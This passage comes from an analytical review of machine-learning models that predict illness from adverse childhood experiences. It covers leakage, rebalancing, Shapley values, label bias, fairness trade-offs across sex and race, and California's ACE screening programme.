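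But 69% of the children had no ACEs, so classing every child as having none would have been right 69% of the time. In the published test results, 3,927 children had at least one ACE, and the forest classed 1,991 of them, just over half, as having none. That includes 43.5% of the children with two or more. The forest was least accurate on children with exactly one ACE, classifying only 40% of them correctly. *Childhood Environmental Instabilities and Their Behavioral Implications*, which also predicts exposure, had the same difficulty with this group.

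The survey recorded family circumstances and ACEs at the same time, so the study doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the adversity in advance. For example, a child may miss school because of violence at home that started years ago. Tawiah and colleagues also dropped every child with a missing answer. Because the survey asked the questions on school only about children aged 6 and over, this should have removed all younger children, yet 28% of the sample is under 6. Dropping incomplete records also lowered the share of children with any ACE from 38% to 31%, so the families the model is meant to find are underrepresented in its data.

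### What the ACE features add

The direct way to find out what ACEs contribute to a model's predictions is to train the model with and without them and compare the two versions on the same people. None of the studies above reports this comparison.

Afzal and colleagues write that their models, which included ACE data, did as well as or better than earlier models based on social circumstances. But the earlier models used other data and predicted other outcomes, so any difference may not come from the ACE data. Hill and colleagues report in their abstract that removing symptoms lowers the AUC by 0.09 and that adding brain scans doesn't raise it. For ACEs they give only a ranking, below sleep.

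Simple theory suggests that the loss would be small. Suppose that a model's score and the ACE score both form bell curves, and that the two are unrelated among people who become ill and among people who don't. If the averages of the ill and the well are d₁ standard deviations apart on one score and d₂ on the other, then on the best combination of the two they are d apart, where

d² = d₁² + d₂²

The table shows the effect of adding an ACE score with an AUC of 0.60, about the AUC that ACE scores achieved on their own in the British and New Zealand cohorts.

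| AUC without ACEs | AUC with ACEs |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.84 | 0.85 |

Adding ACEs to a model would usually improve its predictions less if the model already includes features that overlap with them, such as income, family conflict and current symptoms.

*What machine learning teaches us about depression prediction across the life course* (Geurgas, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of depression in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. A model that combined a polygenic score with early-life risk factors had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the polygenic score alone. Removing the early-life factors therefore lowered the AUC by 0.05. This is probably near the largest drop to expect, since the remaining model used only weak genetic information about each person.

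The Calgary study partly tests whether it matters which ACEs a model uses and how they are encoded. With all ten ACEs as separate features, the AUC was 0.604. With only the four that involve threat, such as physical abuse, it was 0.608, and with only the other six it was 0.607. Removing either group therefore did not lower the AUC. A simple count of ACEs did slightly better, at 0.621, so encoding them separately didn't help either.

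In the ABCD sample of traumatised children, neither the number nor the type of traumatic events was among the most influential predictors. Tutus and colleagues also compared children with and without lasting anxiety or low mood on each feature separately. A random child from the first group had experienced more traumatic events than a random child from the second about 54% of the time. The first child scored higher on a questionnaire about sensitivity to punishment 70% of the time, which is nearly as high as the AUC of the whole model.

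This comparison puts ACEs at a disadvantage because every child in the sample had experienced at least one event and most had experienced only one. A feature that hardly varies can't predict much. The same applies to the English cohort, where new depressive symptoms affected 20.4% of people with one ACE and 26.7% of people with three or more. Leaving out people with no ACEs removes the contrast that gives the score most of its predictive value.

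Models can also use information about adversity from variables that aren't labelled as ACEs. The most influential features in the ABCD trauma study included caregivers' mental health problems, family conflict and weak parental supervision, which the researchers treat as a sign of neglect. A parent's mental illness is one of the ten standard ACEs. Deleting every column labelled "ACE" from this dataset would therefore leave much of the information in place, and the small drop in accuracy would be weak evidence of how much childhood matters.

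ACEs probably help a model most when it has little other data. In *Apply Machine Learning to Predict Risk for Adolescent Depression*, a study of 269 Kenyan adolescents, childhood adversity alone was a weak predictor, and adding recent stress and school problems improved the models significantly. Recent stress is also easier to ask about than childhood adversity.

### Whether flexible algorithms do better

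Researchers often justify machine learning by arguing that adversities combine in complicated ways that logistic regression misses. If so, flexible algorithms should predict clearly better than logistic regression. The table compares their AUCs within the same study.

| Study and outcome | Logistic regression | Flexible algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues, depression | 0.705 | 0.702 (random forest) |
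| Afzal and colleagues, diabetes | 0.772 | 0.784 (random forest) |
| Lin and colleagues, later depressive symptoms | 0.696 | 0.701 (random forest) |
| Tutus and colleagues, aggression and rule-breaking | 0.828 | 0.826 (support vector machine) |
| Hou and colleagues, six problems | 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.85 (random forest) |

The differences between models are tiny. In Afzal and colleagues' study, the forest model's largest lead over logistic regression was 0.019, for cancer, although it ranked first for 10 of the 13 conditions and they concluded that non-linear models outperformed the linear one. Geurgas and colleagues predicted depression from what American teenagers had reported up to 14 years earlier, and their best algorithm beat logistic regression by 0.02. Zainal and Hsu (2024) studied 931 adults, using childhood maltreatment among 46 predictors of depression nine years later. The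 best of their six models was the elastic net, a form of regression.

One reason is that the data are mostly answers to yes/no questions, where an algorithm that can fit curves has no advantage because a straight line already fits two points. The algorithm could still gain from combinations, such as a violent father who also drinks, but errors in the answers make combinations less reliable than single items. If two unrelated answers each have a reliability of 0.7, the reliability of their product is only about 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Adversities may well interact in real life, but a model may be unable to detect this from a questionnaire.

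### How a good result can mislead

*Leakage* occurs when a feature contains information that exists only because of the outcome. In Afzal and colleagues' model of diabetes, two of the top three features recorded whether and how much people monitored their blood sugar or blood pressure. People often have their blood sugar tested because a doctor suspects or has already found a problem. The model learns this link from the training data, and testing doesn't expose the fault because the test data come from the same survey and contain the same link. In a clinic, a prediction would matter for patients nobody has thought to test, but the model would lack its most useful clue about them.

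Leakage can be subtler. The survey that Tawiah and colleagues used normally counts difficulty affording basics such as food as an ACE, and lack of food was one of their strongest predictors, so the model may partly predict an answer from itself. Lin and colleagues guarded against leakage by leaving out self-rated health and difficulty with daily tasks, because both are closely related to depression, and by filling in missing values separately for the training and test data.

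*Rebalancing* changes how common the outcome is. Only about 4% of the BRFSS sample had had a stroke. Afzal and colleagues randomly discarded people without one until the two groups were equal, which stops an algorithm from ignoring the rarer group. But the model then learns that half of all people have had a stroke, and its probabilities are far too high. If p is the real base rate, the correct odds are

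true odds = model's odds × p / (1 − p)

A predicted probability of 80% means odds of 4. With a base rate of 4.2%, the true odds are 4 × 0.042 / 0.958, or 0.18, and the true probability is about 15%.

The AUC doesn't reveal the problem. Accuracy does change with how common a condition is, but Afzal and colleagues rebalanced the data before setting aside the test group, so their test was unrealistic too. The stroke model was right about 71.5% of the time. If it was equally accurate for people with and without a stroke, 71.5% of its flags were correct in the test. Among 1,000 ordinary respondents, it would correctly flag 30 of the 42 who had had a stroke and wrongly flag 273 others, so only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The researchers acknowledge that their method may produce more false positives in practice. They could have corrected the probabilities with the formula above.

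Leaving the data unbalanced causes a different problem, because accuracy can then be misleading. The English depression model was 78.2% accurate, but predicting that nobody would develop symptoms would have been 78.8% accurate, since 1,512 of the 1,920 participants stayed free of them. At a cutoff of 50%, the model found only about 36 of the 408 people who developed symptoms. Lin and colleagues report this and describe the model as exploratory.

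They also report a fairer measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.156, only about 7% lower than the 0.167 that would come from giving everyone the average risk of 21%.

The last fault is the lack of *external validation*. Bhattarai and colleagues call their test external, but it used a random quarter of the same patients at the same clinics. Such a test can detect overfitting, where a model memorises chance patterns in the training data, and here it did, but it can't show how the model would perform where people or procedures differ. In Calgary, patients with a relative in prison were hardly more likely than others to visit an emergency department (odds ratio 1.05), whereas patients with no answer to that question clearly were (1.57). A model that relies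 on missing answers may fail at a clinic where they are missing for other reasons.

Models built on health records have the same weakness. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found five such models, and nobody had tested any of them in a different health system. The transfer from England to the United States is therefore encouraging, because the AUC fell by only 0.008. But only 165 of the 2,015 Americans had complete data on the predictors, so much of that test relied on values the researchers had filled in statistically.

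### How a model's features share the credit

Most of these studies rank their features by importance, often with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Revealing a person's features to the model one at a time shows how much each one changes the prediction. This change depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

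Suppose a model gives an average person a 20% risk of depression. Given only that Anna's father drank, it puts her risk at 30%. Given only that he insulted her, it puts her risk at 32%, and given both facts, at 35%.

| Order | Credit to drinking | Credit to insults |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking, then insults | 10 points | 5 points |
| Insults, then drinking | 3 points | 12 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6.5 points | 8.5 points |

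The two values add up to the 15 points by which Anna's risk exceeds the average. Ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so software uses shortcuts. To rank features for a whole sample, researchers average each feature's values over everyone, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.

When features are closely correlated, the division of credit between them becomes arbitrary. If household drinking and household drug use almost always occur together, and 30% of people report both, a logistic model can put the weight on either one, or split it, and make the same predictions for everyone whose two answers match. In such a model, a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is its weight times the difference between the person's answer and the average answer. For someone who reports both problems, each feature's Shapley value is therefore its weight times 0.7 (1 − 0.3).

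| Weight on drinking | Weight on drugs | Credit to drinking | Credit to drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 |

Replacing a few people in the training data could move the model from the top row to the bottom one. A newspaper might then report that drug use matters and drinking doesn't, or the reverse, even though the models are equally accurate.

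The BRFSS studies are prone to this problem because they include both the individual ACEs and their total. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the total is the stronger predictor, but this conclusion seems to depend on how they measured importance. They didn't use Shapley values. For random forests, they used a measure that tends to favour features with many possible values, because the trees have more places to split them. The total number of ACEs is such a feature, and it made the top five for asthma. For logistic regression, they used the size of the weights, which favours yes/no features because a weight gives the effect of a one-unit change, and that is a yes/no feature's whole range. The top ACE in logistic regression was a yes/no item, living with someone mentally ill. Age shows the same effect, ranking first in seven of the ten forests but missing from the top five in both logistic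 models.

An importance score also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. AIFS reports "being male" among the key predictors of depression, though women report more depression than men in most surveys. More likely, sex was an important feature and someone misread which sex had the higher predicted risk. Tawiah and colleagues report that being female was the strongest predictor of ACEs, even though 31.5% of girls and 31% of boys had at least one. The researchers suggest that boys and girls may experience different kinds of ACE, but a coding error could also produce this result.

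A variable can be important to a model's predictions without causing the illness, and confusing the two is the most tempting mistake. *Duke AI model predicts risks, possible causes of youth mental illness* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2025) reported that Hill's model had "identified underlying causes", such as disturbed sleep. Poor sleep may be a cause, but it is also a common early symptom of depression, and it would predict later illness in either case.

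The ranking also does not show that sleep matters more than adversity. If adversity made children ill only by disrupting their sleep, adding ACEs to a model that already included sleep would not improve its predictions. The model would assign ACEs no importance, even though preventing the adversity would have prevented the illness. Features closer to the outcome in the causal chain tend to push earlier ones down the ranking.

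The three ABCD teams used the same cohort but found different top predictors. Hill's team found sleep and Hou's found mild existing symptoms, while Tutus's team found sensitivity to punishment for anxiety and low mood, and family conflict for aggression. Ballard (2025), in *Social conflict among strongest predictors of teen mental health concerns*, describes another model, from Washington University, in which family fights and bullying were the top predictors. The paper on that model, *Mapping multimodal risk factors to mental health outcomes* (2025), reports that even the best models explained at most 40% of the variation between individuals. The rankings differ partly because the teams chose different features and outcomes, so none of them is a ranking of what harms children most.

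### What a convincing study would report

The current reporting standard for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024. It covers both regression and machine learning. Among other things, it asks researchers to:

- say where and when the data were collected, and how they defined and measured the outcome and every predictor
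- explain how they handled missing data and chose the sample size
- say whether they rebalanced the data, and whether they corrected the probabilities afterwards
- describe how the development data differ from the test data
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups
- publish the model in enough detail for other people to calculate predictions and test it

A study can satisfy every item on the checklist and still describe a bad model, because the checklist covers only reporting. It also has no item specifically about what one group of features adds to a model, which is the main question about ACEs.

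To measure how much ACEs add to a prediction, researchers would start with what a clinic already knows or can easily ask, such as age, sex, earlier diagnoses and a short symptom questionnaire. They would fit one logistic regression with these features and another that also includes ACEs, then test both on the same people, preferably in another place. They would report the difference in AUC with its own confidence interval. The interval for the English depression model ran from 0.672 to 0.727, so comparing two separate intervals of that width could easily miss a gain of 0.01 or 0.02. Researchers should also compare calibration and net benefit, because a small gain in AUC may not change any decisions. A more complex algorithm would have to outperform the regression by enough to justify the added complexity.

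The sample should include people with no ACEs, and everyone should be free of the illness at the start. Of the studies here, Lin and colleagues' comes closest in its methods. They tested their model on external data, compared it with logistic regression and openly reported the cases it missed, but the model has no ACE features to remove.

Retraining the 65 models of Afzal and colleagues without the ACE columns would give a first indication of how much those columns add to the predictions. The BRFSS data are public, and the paper reports that a single training run took 38 seconds on average, so running each model once would take about 40 minutes.

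## Where the errors fall: differences by sex, race and social position

An AUC is an average over a whole sample, so a score with a respectable AUC can still miss most of the girls who are ill or produce most of its false positives among Black boys. This can happen if the questions suit some groups better than others, or if official files contain far more about some families than others. It can also happen because many models are trained to predict a diagnosis, which people get only if they see a doctor.

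### Questions that work differently

The usual ACE questionnaires tend to underestimate adversity among ethnic minorities. Meehan, Lewis and Danese point out that many of the adversities missing from these questionnaires, such as community violence and discrimination, have mattered more in the lives of those groups. For example, a girl from a loving home who has seen two shootings on her street would score 0, the same as a girl from a quiet suburb.

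Some groups also leave more questions blank. Grigsby, Larson and colleagues (2024) studied 58,278 adults in 11 states who took the ACE module of the 2021 BRFSS (*Non-response to ACE items is associated with demographic variables and health indicators*). About 10% of White adults declined to answer or said "don't know" to at least one question, compared with 18% of Black adults and 14% of Hispanic and Asian adults. The odds of a depression diagnosis were 1.49 times as high for people who left one to three questions blank as for people who answered everything. A model that counts a blank as "no" will therefore underestimate the risk of many people in worse health than average, and will do so most often for Black adults.

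*Psychometric evaluation of an Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) measurement tool*, however, concludes that the BRFSS questions are free from measurement bias. It used 97,314 responses from 2019 to test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying level of adversity tend to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. The questions were invariant across age, race, sex, socioeconomic status, gender identity and sexual orientation.

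That conclusion is too broad. The test can detect a single question that works differently in one group, such as a question on divorce that Hispanic respondents interpret differently. But if a group underreports every kind of adversity to a similar degree, it appears to have had better childhoods. The test also doesn't check whether the same score corresponds to the same risk of illness in each group.

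### Testing the score group by group

One way to check this is the E/O index, which Hanson (2017), in *Assessing the Calibration of Actuarial Risk Scales*, explains for tools that predict reoffending. It is the number of cases a model expects divided by the number observed. Imagine a model that gives 1,000 adolescents an average risk of 10%:

| | Adolescents | Expected cases | Observed cases | E/O |
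|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 500 | 50 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Girls | 500 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it overestimates the boys' risk by a quarter and underestimates the girls'.

A similar pattern appeared in a national study of 10,148 American adolescents, published in Prevention Science in 2022. Participants answered ten questions about childhood adversity and took diagnostic interviews for PTSD, depression and externalizing disorders, which involve problems such as aggression. In the whole sample, the AUC was at least 0.64 for each diagnosis, and the confidence intervals for E/O included 1. When the researchers split the sample into eight groups by sex and race or ethnicity, the calibration no longer held across them. The AUC was lower for several diagnoses among Black boys and Hispanic girls, and the score was most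 useful for White girls.

According to Meehan, Lewis and Danese, cutoffs of two and of four ACEs both wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of Black boys who had no disorder (false positives) and missed a disproportionate number of Hispanic girls who had one (false negatives).

Every participant had a diagnostic interview, so unequal access to care can't explain these results. The interviews may be less accurate in some groups, though. Adversity and illness were also measured at the same time, so the study can't show who would become ill later.

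Choi and Cohen (2025) returned to the question with a smaller sample in *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health*, using data on 839 adolescents, many of them already known to child protection services. At age 12, boys and girls reported almost the same number of types of maltreatment, so a model based on that number would predict about 20 cases of trauma-related illness in each sex. There were 14 cases among the boys and 27 among the girls, so the E/O was about 1.4 for boys and 0.8 for girls.

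A measure of how often maltreatment had happened had an AUC of 0.84 among White adolescents and 0.67 among Black adolescents. Choi and Cohen report that it underestimated risk in the White group. But 5.0% of the White adolescents were ill, close to the 4.9% in the whole sample, so the average prediction for them can't have been far off. The main fault was that predictions were too low for White adolescents who had suffered a lot of maltreatment and too high for those who had suffered little.

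These results come from 11 ill White adolescents and 20 ill Black ones, and Choi and Cohen treat comparisons with fewer than 20 cases in a group as exploratory. They recommend prioritizing questions on emotional abuse, for which they found no significant unfairness. Yet the AUCs for emotional abuse were 0.84 or 0.85 among White adolescents and 0.67 among Black ones, almost the same gap as before. With so few cases, a test can easily miss a large difference.

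Another option is to ask about the effects of adversity. In one study, 584 adolescents answered questionnaires about violence in their families, relationships and neighbourhoods, and about two kinds of bias in their thinking. Threat biases included hostility and negative beliefs formed after trauma, and reward biases concerned how much the adolescents looked forward to and enjoyed pleasant things. The researchers measured symptoms at the start and a year later. Beliefs formed after trauma predicted later post-traumatic stress with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.78, and with similar accuracy across groups. They predicted depression less well (0.56 to 0.70). Exposure to neighbourhood violence was the best predictor of violent behaviour, especially among boys. Machine learning did little to improve the predictions.

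These questions are less intrusive than asking a 14-year-old about abuse at home. But negative beliefs about oneself and the world are also a recognised symptom of PTSD, so part of what the study found may be early symptoms predicting later ones.

### When more records look like more risk

A family that claims benefits, lives in social housing and has a social worker meets many officials who keep records. A richer family can have the same troubles without officials knowing, and can pay for a private therapist whose notes never reach a public database. The first family will therefore have a longer file, even if the children in both families had the same experiences.

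*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2019) gives the example of a factory where managers watch one group of workers more closely and so observe more errors in that group. The same applies to diagnoses, because a teacher or social worker who sees a child every week is more likely to notice depression and arrange a referral. A model trained on diagnoses therefore predicts who gets diagnosed, which is a distorted stand-in for who is depressed. This distortion in the recorded outcome is called label bias.

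To see how a model can mistake surveillance for risk, imagine that 30% of children suffer neglect, both in families that services monitor and in other families. Depression affects 40% of neglected children and 10% of the rest. In monitored families, services record 90% of neglect and doctors diagnose 80% of depression. In other families, the figures are 30% and 40%. Now take only the children with no neglect on file:

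| Children with no recorded neglect | Monitored families | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Actually neglected | 4% | 23% |
| Actually depressed | 11% | 17% |
| Diagnosed with depression | 9% | 7% |

A record that shows no adversity is good evidence of a safe childhood only if services were monitoring the family. Among children with such records, those from unmonitored families are therefore at higher risk, but a model that uses data on which families are monitored will rank them lower, because fewer of them have a diagnosis. Testing the model on new data from the same services wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the new diagnoses would be incomplete in the same way.

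Removing the monitoring feature would give both groups of children a risk of about 8%. That is too low for both, but it no longer puts them in the wrong order. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a general version of this result. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the feature in question and X the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y (or at least does no harm) whenever, among people with the same X,

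Z is positively correlated with Y′ and negatively correlated with Y, or the reverse.

Their main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. In simulated data, adding neighbourhood as a predictor always improved the prediction of arrests, but it made the prediction of crime worse when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

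The rule is hard to apply because the correlation with Y, the true outcome, can't be calculated from the data. Analysts have to assume it or estimate it by measuring Y in a smaller sample. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, the usual advice to include more features still holds.

### A model for children in social care in Wales

Crowley, Parkin and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*, built a model on this kind of record. They linked 18 Welsh datasets covering health, education and social care. Of about 1.1 million children, 46,744 had been in contact with social care. The researchers excluded children under 10 and those with missing links or no information on mental health, which left 26,820. The model was meant to help social workers decide which children might need a referral to specialist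 mental health services.

The team started from a list of 287 risk factors that experts had agreed on. The databases had measures for 110 of these, and 41 had data for at least a fifth of the children. With diagnosis and treatment codes added, the model had 158 features. The researchers removed psychiatric and self-harm codes because they would have revealed the outcome. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, performed best. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.75 (0.73–0.78), slightly better than logistic regression. The most influential features were age, being in local authority care, substance misuse, temporary exclusion from school and a parent's mental health problems.

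The team then compared the model's performance by sex and ethnicity, using equalised odds, which requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in every group, and predictive parity, which requires the same of positive and negative predictive values. The model did not fully meet either criterion. Sensitivity and positive predictive value were higher for boys, while specificity and negative predictive value were higher for girls. Among Black children, sensitivity was 0, meaning the model identified none of those who had a mental health problem.

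The alarming sensitivity of 0 for Black children may be weaker evidence of a racial difference than it appears. Nearly 90% of the cohort was White, and the fairness test used a fifth of the children, so it must have included few Black children with a mental health problem. If there were ten, and the model's true sensitivity for them was 20%, it would still miss all ten about 11% of the time. The boosting model also had low sensitivity in every group. The researchers had given extra weight to children with problems in the logistic regression, but the software didn't allow this for gradient boosting. The logistic model balanced sensitivity and specificity better, although it too was worse at detecting problems in girls and in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children.

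The outcome label is a deeper problem. A child counted as having a mental health problem only if they had been diagnosed, treated by specialist services or put on those services' waiting list. If a girl was depressed and nobody referred her, she was recorded as healthy, and a model that correctly identified her would be marked wrong. Crowley and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that children in social care are more closely monitored than most. But monitoring varies among these children. Those in local authority care have regular health assessments, so being in care may be an influential feature partly because of those checks, as well as because of what the children have been through.

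Other features are also hard to interpret. Missing data on health checks predicted a mental health problem, while missed dental checks and immunisations were associated with a lower risk. Crowley and colleagues suggest quirks of the dataset, unmeasured protective factors or chance as explanations. It also seems plausible that families who don't take a child to the dentist may not take the child to a psychiatrist either, so these children's problems go unrecorded. The way the researchers cut off the records may also have contributed. For children with a problem, they used only information from before it first appeared, but for the others they used everything up to the last social care record. If that gave the children without a problem more years of data, they had more time in which to miss a check-up.

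### Equal calibration or equal error rates

Some of the differences between Welsh boys and girls were unavoidable, because an imperfect model cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. In the data, 21.3% of boys and 18.4% of girls had a mental health problem.

Suppose a score flags some people as high risk. In each of two groups, 50% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people are ill, so the score means the same thing in both. The groups differ only in how many people are at high risk.

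| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, ill / well | 250 / 250 | 100 / 100 |
| Not flagged, ill / well | 50 / 450 | 80 / 720 |
| Base rate | 30% | 18% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 250/300 = 83% | 100/180 = 56% |
| Well people wrongly flagged | 250/700 = 36% | 100/820 = 12% |

The score misses ill people much more often in group B, and gives well people false alarms three times as often in group A. A different score with group A's error rates in both groups would flag 150 ill people and 293 well ones in group B, so only 34% of its flags there would be correct, compared with 50% in group A. This is because equal error rates give both groups the same positive likelihood ratio, so a flag multiplies the odds of illness by the same number in both. If the groups start from different odds, they end with different odds. The conflict disappears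 only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

So the designers of a score have to choose. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue for accurate risk estimates and a single threshold, using diabetes as their example. They assume that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Among patients with diabetes, that threshold leaves 1.7% of White patients unscreened and less than 0.1% of Asian patients. Equalising the two rates at 0.7% would mean screening White patients from a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only from 2.5%. Both groups would be worse off, because some White patients would have pointless tests and some Asian patients would miss useful ones. On this view, unequal error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group and aren't evidence of unfair treatment.

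The case for equal error rates is stronger when a flag can do harm. If a flag led to an investigation of the parents, 36% of the innocent families in group A in the table would go through one, compared with 12% in group B, even though the score is well calibrated. If the higher base rate in group A comes from poverty or past discrimination, these families bear an extra burden because of it. Calibration also depends on how accurate the label is. A model can be perfectly calibrated to diagnoses and still underestimate illness in any group that rarely sees a doctor. Error rates have the same problem, since they depend on the same diagnoses.

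The argument for calibration seems stronger when an ACE score leads to an offer of help and researchers have measured the outcome well, because people with the same risk then get the same offer. When a flag casts suspicion on someone, the number of false alarms in each group deserves much more weight.

### Remedies and what they cost

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise one error rate while making another unequal. To raise sensitivity in group B from 56% to 83%, a clinic would have to flag 500 more people from the low-risk level, which would find 50 more ill people and add 450 false alarms. False alarms would then affect 67% of well people in group B, compared with 36% in group A. Separate thresholds make more sense if the consequences of a flag really differ between groups, for example if one group has to travel much further for the assessment.

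*Recalibration* adjusts the predicted probabilities until they match the observed rates in each group. It would fix the invented model that overestimated boys' risk and underestimated girls'. But it doesn't change the order of people within a group, so it can't raise a low AUC like the one for Black boys in the 2022 study. It also needs enough cases in each group, and the 11 ill White adolescents in Choi and Cohen's sample are far too few. If the label is biased, recalibration can make the predictions less accurate. For example, if doctors diagnose only 40% of depression in one group, recalibrating to the diagnoses will lower that group's predicted risk towards the diagnosed rate, which is too low.

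Recalibration by race also requires the patient's race as an input, which many designers prefer to leave out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the effect of omitting it in the diabetes example, using survey data on 18,000 Americans. A model based only on age and body-mass index put the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient of normal weight at 1.15%, when the true figure for such patients was close to 2%. Without race as an input, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one they didn't need. The researchers accept that there may be good reasons to exclude race anyway, such as avoiding the impression that racial differences in disease are biological.

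The usual proposal for parental imprisonment is to drop the item from the score. Whether a father goes to prison depends on what he did, but also on how heavily the police patrol his street and how the courts sentence people like him. Two children whose fathers both sold drugs can therefore get different ACE scores. If the model predicts something that also depends on official attention, such as a report to child protection services, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' argument suggests that including the item may well do more harm than good.

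The argument for deleting the question about imprisonment is weaker if the outcome is depression and everyone is interviewed to diagnose it. Losing a parent to prison can harm a child, and deleting the question would lower the scores of children who suffered this by one point, so a child who scored 4 would fall below the usual cutoff. The change might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because other items carry some of the same information. In the 2021 BRFSS, Grigsby and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between living with someone who went to prison and living with someone who used drugs.

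None of these adjustments corrects the label. To do that, researchers would have to give the same diagnostic interview to a random sample of children, including those no service has ever contacted. This is expensive, especially for small groups. To estimate a model's sensitivity among Black children to within about 10 percentage points, they would need up to 96 Black children with a mental health problem. If a fifth of Black children had one, they would have to interview about 480.

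## What happens when the score is acted on

Missed cases and false alarms matter because people act on the score. Suppose Anna is 45, has an ACE score of 4, and is insured through Medi-Cal, California's health plan for people on low incomes. Her doctor can go through the ten-item questionnaire with her and claim $29 for doing so. Because she scored 4, the claim carries a billing code that means "high risk for toxic stress". The code doesn't provide any treatment, so whether the screening helps Anna depends on what her doctor offers next.

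### California's screening programme

California started paying doctors to screen patients for adverse childhood experiences in January 2020, under its ACEs Aware programme. Doctors qualify by taking a free two-hour online course, and can claim once a year for each child and once in a lifetime for each adult. According to ACEs Aware (2026), clinicians had screened about 3.05 million people by June 2025, 70% of them under 18. About 8% of the children and 20% of the adults had a high-risk score of 4 or more, roughly 350,000 people in total. The state also requires private insurers to pay for screening, but it doesn't track those cases (CalMatters, 2022).

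ACEs Aware's *ACE Clinical Workflows Algorithms and ACE Associated Health Conditions* (2019) sets out a routine in which a receptionist or clinical worker hands the PEARLS form to the parent, and a doctor or medical assistant copies the score into the child's electronic record. The doctor discusses the answers with the family, writes a treatment plan and reviews it before the next visit. From the age of 12, patients can fill in a form themselves. If the parent's and teenager's scores differ, the doctor should use the higher one. Using the higher score catches more adversity but also produces more flags.

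The doctor then combines the score with the child's health conditions, using a chart from ACEs Aware (2020):

| ACE score | Has a listed health condition | Risk of toxic stress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Low |
| 1 to 3 | No | Intermediate |
| 1 to 3 | Yes | High |
| 4 or more | Yes or no | High |

There are only two billing codes, one for scores of 4 or more and one for scores of 0 to 3, which means "lower risk". A girl with asthma whose parents divorced can therefore be recorded as high risk in the clinic's chart and lower risk in the insurer's data. Both systems could easily have missed Ben, whose uncle abused him for six years. At eight, he would have depended on his mother to fill in the form, and if she didn't know about the abuse, his score would have been 0.

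After a screening, the doctor may refer the patient to a therapist, a nutritionist or a social worker. Both billing codes leave this decision to the doctor, calling for treatment only "as necessary". But the score does seem to influence doctors. RAND's *California's ACEs Aware Initiative Has Made Substantial Early Progress* (2025), an evaluation that used clinics' electronic records, found that clinicians made more referrals and took other actions more often for patients with higher scores.

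### The arguments for and against asking

Vincent Felitti, who led the 1998 study, wants doctors to ask everyone about adverse childhood experiences. Gordon and Felitti argue that the questions can uncover ongoing abuse, reveal a child's suicidal thoughts, or bring out something an adult has never told anybody. Many people sexually abused as Boy Scouts, for example, first disclosed it after 29 years, at an average age of 42. Felitti's department asked 440,000 adult patients about their childhoods and, by his account, had no negative experiences. Patients often thanked the staff for the chance to talk.

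That is a doctor's recollection of his own clinic, but other evidence also suggests that most patients don't mind. In RAND's evaluation, patients and caregivers generally felt comfortable with the questions, and none reported lasting harm. *Patient and Caregiver Perspectives on Implementation of ACE Screening* (2023) found similar views in interviews with teenagers and caregivers in Los Angeles. *An Assessment of Harm in Adults* (Inch, Olmstead and Kaschor, 2025) surveyed 260 patients at a Canadian clinic and found that 82% felt comfortable discussing stressful childhood experiences with their healthcare provider. People with higher ACE scores tended to be slightly less comfortable (a correlation of 0.17). However, all of these people had agreed to take part, and anyone who would have found the questions unbearable probably declined.

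A clinic can also use screening to learn what its patients need. If a mother writes on the PEARLS form that the family is running out of food, a social worker can act on that the same day, without predicting anything.

The most important claim for screening is that it finds children in danger, but there is little direct evidence for this. McBain, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of adverse childhood experience training, screening, and response*, reviewed 58 studies of ACE programmes in primary care. One of them looked at whether doctors reported more suspected child abuse after training, and found no change. A single study can't settle the matter, and a doctor may help a family without making a report. But supporters of screening have not produced a count of the children it has brought to safety.

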